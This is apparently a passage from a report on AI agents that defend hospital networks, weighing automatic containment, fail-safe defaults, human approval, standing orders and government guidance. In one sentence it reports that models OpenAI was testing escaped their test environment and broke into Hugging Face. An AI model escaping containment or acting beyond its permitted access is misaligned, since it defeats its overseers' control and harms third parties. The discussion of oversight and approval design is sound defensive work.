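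Huynh and colleagues' prototype won't block addresses on a protected list. It checks the list when an alert arrives and again just before acting, in case somebody has added an address in between. Such a list prevents the worst mistakes, but it also shields an intruder who takes over a protected machine from automatic blocking. The hospital should therefore have another response ready for each protected machine, such as an immediate call to a named person.

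SENTINEL-RL would first try each action on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only server that translates names into addresses. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe this check but do not report testing it.

An attacker may also provoke isolation on purpose. Somebody who controls one laptop could send the hospital's scheduling server enough odd requests, or misuse enough of its accounts, that the agent isolates the server. This would stop scheduling without the attacker having to break into the server. If each isolation lasts an hour, five in a night would stop scheduling for five hours.

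The hospital could limit the agent to two isolations a night, but an attacker who knew this could trigger both before starting the real attack. It would be better if the agent switched to blocking unusual connections once it reached the limit. Attackers would have less reason to provoke that block because it stops very little work.

Containment can disconnect people who have nothing to do with the attack. Huynh and colleagues note that many computers on a school or college network can share one address, so blocking that address cuts them all off. In a hospital, it might cut off a whole ward. Containment can also come too late. If the intruder has already copied the supplier's password to a second machine, they can continue from there even after the server is isolated.

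### What the human receives, and who it should be

The first message to the analyst should be short and state what the server did and when, which account it used, what the agent has blocked, when the block ends, how to lift it sooner and what will happen if nobody replies. SENTINEL-RL attaches the rollback script to the analyst's case file. The message should probably leave out the agent's verdict, since verdicts may have biased analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial.

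SENTINEL-RL took a median of 6.3 seconds to get from the first sign of trouble to a recommendation on the analyst's screen, and a language model spent 3.8 of those seconds writing the explanation. Another 2.3 seconds were spent waiting for the counter to reach 25 sign-ins, a delay that mostly reflects the test data's rate of ten events a second. The breakdown includes no time for human approval, although the paper's summary describes the 6.3 seconds as a full cycle that includes it. In recorded sign-ins from Los Alamos, the learned policy found 87% of the attacks, and 91% of the cases it called attacks were real. The tests didn't cover containment, rollback or approval.

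In Huynh and colleagues' prototype, processing an alert took 33 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent on the language model. When eight alerts arrived together and the model could handle only one at a time, one waited almost two minutes. Text written in advance for each type of alert passed all the automatic checks in all 30 runs, whereas the model's text passed in 18 and needed some correction every time. The model was very small, and a current one would surely do better. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a model may still be useful for unfamiliar alerts, which have no prepared text, but they didn't test this. The agent could send the bare facts at once and the explanation when it is ready.

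Other people besides the analyst may need to know. An analyst at an outside operations centre can judge whether the connections look like an intrusion, but the hospital's night manager knows which departments need the server. The supplier knows whether it has scheduled any work, so a two-minute call to the supplier might settle the case.

The NCSC's summary of the Five Eyes guidance, which New Business reproduces, advises organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who owns it, who approves its access and who can stop it. It adds that these people need the power and the incentive to step in. For the hospital, this means somebody on duty at 3 a.m. must have the authority to take the scheduling server offline.

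### If nobody answers

If the hospital's analyst took as long to respond as the one in the 2021 Illinois attack, the decision would come at 6:27 a.m., and an agent that only waited would lose 13 more machines to an intruder. If the agent instead isolated the server at 3 a.m. with a limit of 90 minutes, it would need a rule for what to do at 4:30 a.m., when the limit expired and the analyst had not yet decided.

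| What the agent does at 4:30 a.m. | Service lost by 6:27 a.m. | Further machines lost in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the isolation | 1.5 hours | 7 |
| Keeps the server isolated | About 3.5 hours | 0 |
| Reconnects it but blocks unusual connections | 1.5 hours | 1 |

A time limit protects the hospital if everyone forgets that an isolation is in place, but if all containment ends when the limit expires, an intruder can wait it out. Switching to a narrower block at that point avoids most of the harm in both cases. The agent could also call a second person well before the limit expires, say after 20 minutes without an answer.

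The right default depends on the machine and the time of day. Keeping the server isolated until 6:27 a.m. might be tolerable, but isolating it from 9 a.m. would disrupt every clinic. Blakely and Theron proposed in 2017 that an agent's owners should choose its fail-safe state beforehand. For the hospital, this would mean a short table listing the fail-safe state for each machine at different times of day.

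The Five Eyes agencies' general advice to stop and escalate needs adapting for defence agents. An agent that pays invoices can usually stop safely because they can wait until morning, but if a defence agent stops, the intruder carries on. A defence agent's safe default is therefore more likely to be a limited block than doing nothing.

The same problem arises if staff switch the agent off. SENTINEL-RL's design includes a switch that returns the whole system to simple rule-based logging in under a minute. The hospital would need to decide separately whether the agent's existing blocks stay in place, because lifting them all at once could free an intruder they were containing.

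### Giving control back and learning from the case

Once the analyst decides, the agent has to check that the decision took effect. Huynh and colleagues' prototype records an administrator's approval separately from the result of the action. If the analyst approves isolating the server but the firewall command fails, the record shows that the action was approved but failed, so nobody assumes the server is isolated.

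If the prototype crashes halfway through an action, it compares its records with the firewall when it restarts. If the expected rule is there, it closes the case, and if it can't tell, it puts the case on hold for a human. It never repeats the action automatically, because that could create duplicate rules. This worked in both interrupted cases that Huynh and colleagues tried.

The analyst's decision should determine how much control of the server the agent gets back. If the supplier confirms the work, the agent can lift the block on those connections and watch the server as usual. If the analyst finds an intruder, the server should stay under human control until staff have rebuilt it and changed the supplier's password.

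The agent's learning also needs limits, because a stored answer of "harmless" can lead it to dismiss a later attack that looks similar. The analyst should record why the activity was harmless, and the exception should apply only to the machines and dates that the supplier named.

SENTINEL-RL would use analysts' feedback to improve its policy. Before a new version replaces the old one, it must detect a minimum share of recorded attacks, and engineers can switch back to an earlier version by changing one setting. The check would catch a version that could no longer detect old attacks, but not one that had learned the wrong lesson from a new case. For agents in general, the Five Eyes agencies recommend giving extra attention to cases where a human refused an action, and reducing an agent's autonomy after failures. None of these sources measures whether an agent handles the next unfamiliar case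 better after a handover.

### What governments advise

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents built on language models "only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Organisations should classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily they can reverse it. High-impact actions need a human's approval beforehand, for example system resets and the deletion of critical records, where a mistake could do serious harm. The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action, and a human to approve it as well when the stakes are high. The guidance covers agents in every kind of business and illustrates the dangers with invented scenarios, not tests.

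In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied this advice more directly to cyber-defence, just after models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The directorate expects agents to help defenders a great deal, but recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It also wants approval points for riskier actions, and ways to reverse an agent's actions and to halt it.

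Britain's NCSC followed with interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT reports that the interim advice distinguishes between systems that need a person to approve each action first, systems that a person watches and can interrupt, and systems that run with no human review. At the hospital, an analyst would approve a rebuild in advance, but could let the agent block unusual connections while watching and intervene if needed.

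Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, was more cautious in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* in September. Chismon argues that an attacker's problems are largely technical. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises the rest of the argument. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but defenders often have no clear sign of success. Defenders also act on the systems they are trying to protect, so a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

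Chismon suggests starting with tasks such as summarising threat reports for analysts, and judging any automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Blocking the scheduling server's unusual connections does fairly well on most of these, since it affects one machine and staff can lift the block in seconds. It does worse on criticality, because the server is important, and on predictability, because nobody fully knows which connections the server needs. Chismon writes that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use.

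If a human has to weigh each action at the time, the agent must wait until 4 a.m., and the hospital may lose four machines. The hospital's managers could instead approve a type of action in advance, for example by signing an order that lets the agent block unusual connections from any server for up to two hours at night. The Five Eyes agencies ask for "prior human approval" of high-impact actions but don't specify how far in advance. A standing order seems consistent with that wording, though it fits less well with Chismon's view that a human should weigh each action.

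### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of approval steps argue that people who receive many requests stop reading them. Contestants in the hacking contest accepted nearly everything their assistant suggested. At its strictest setting, GuardedAct would send four in five actions to a human. The Five Eyes agencies themselves warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. An analyst who approves everything adds delay but no protection, and the record then wrongly shows that a human checked each decision.

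An agent can ask for approval less often if it may take small, reversible actions alone. The analyst then sees only requests for larger actions, such as the rebuild, and has time to read them. This works only if actions are sorted correctly, and GuardedAct's restart shows how a scoring rule can let a disruptive action through without approval.

Standing orders let the hospital's managers and clinicians discuss in advance, during the day, what losing the scheduling server for an hour would mean, instead of leaving the decision to one tired analyst at 3 a.m. They can write these orders even for attacks that nobody can foresee, because the orders concern the effect of the agent's action on the hospital, which staff can foresee without knowing anything about the attack.

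Supporters of human approval also point to accountability. Chismon notes that company boards may see little difference between an attack that takes down their systems and a botched defence that does the same, and somebody has to answer for the botched defence. Responsibility may make people more careful, but an analyst with 30 seconds and no knowledge of the hospital can't judge a request well and may only take the blame for the agent's mistake.

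The hospital can test whether analysts read the requests they approve by occasionally inserting one that should clearly be refused, such as isolating a healthy server that intensive care depends on, with the action itself disabled. If analysts refuse 18 out of 20 such requests, they are reading them. If they refuse only two, the hospital should send them fewer requests or take the more dangerous actions away from the agent.
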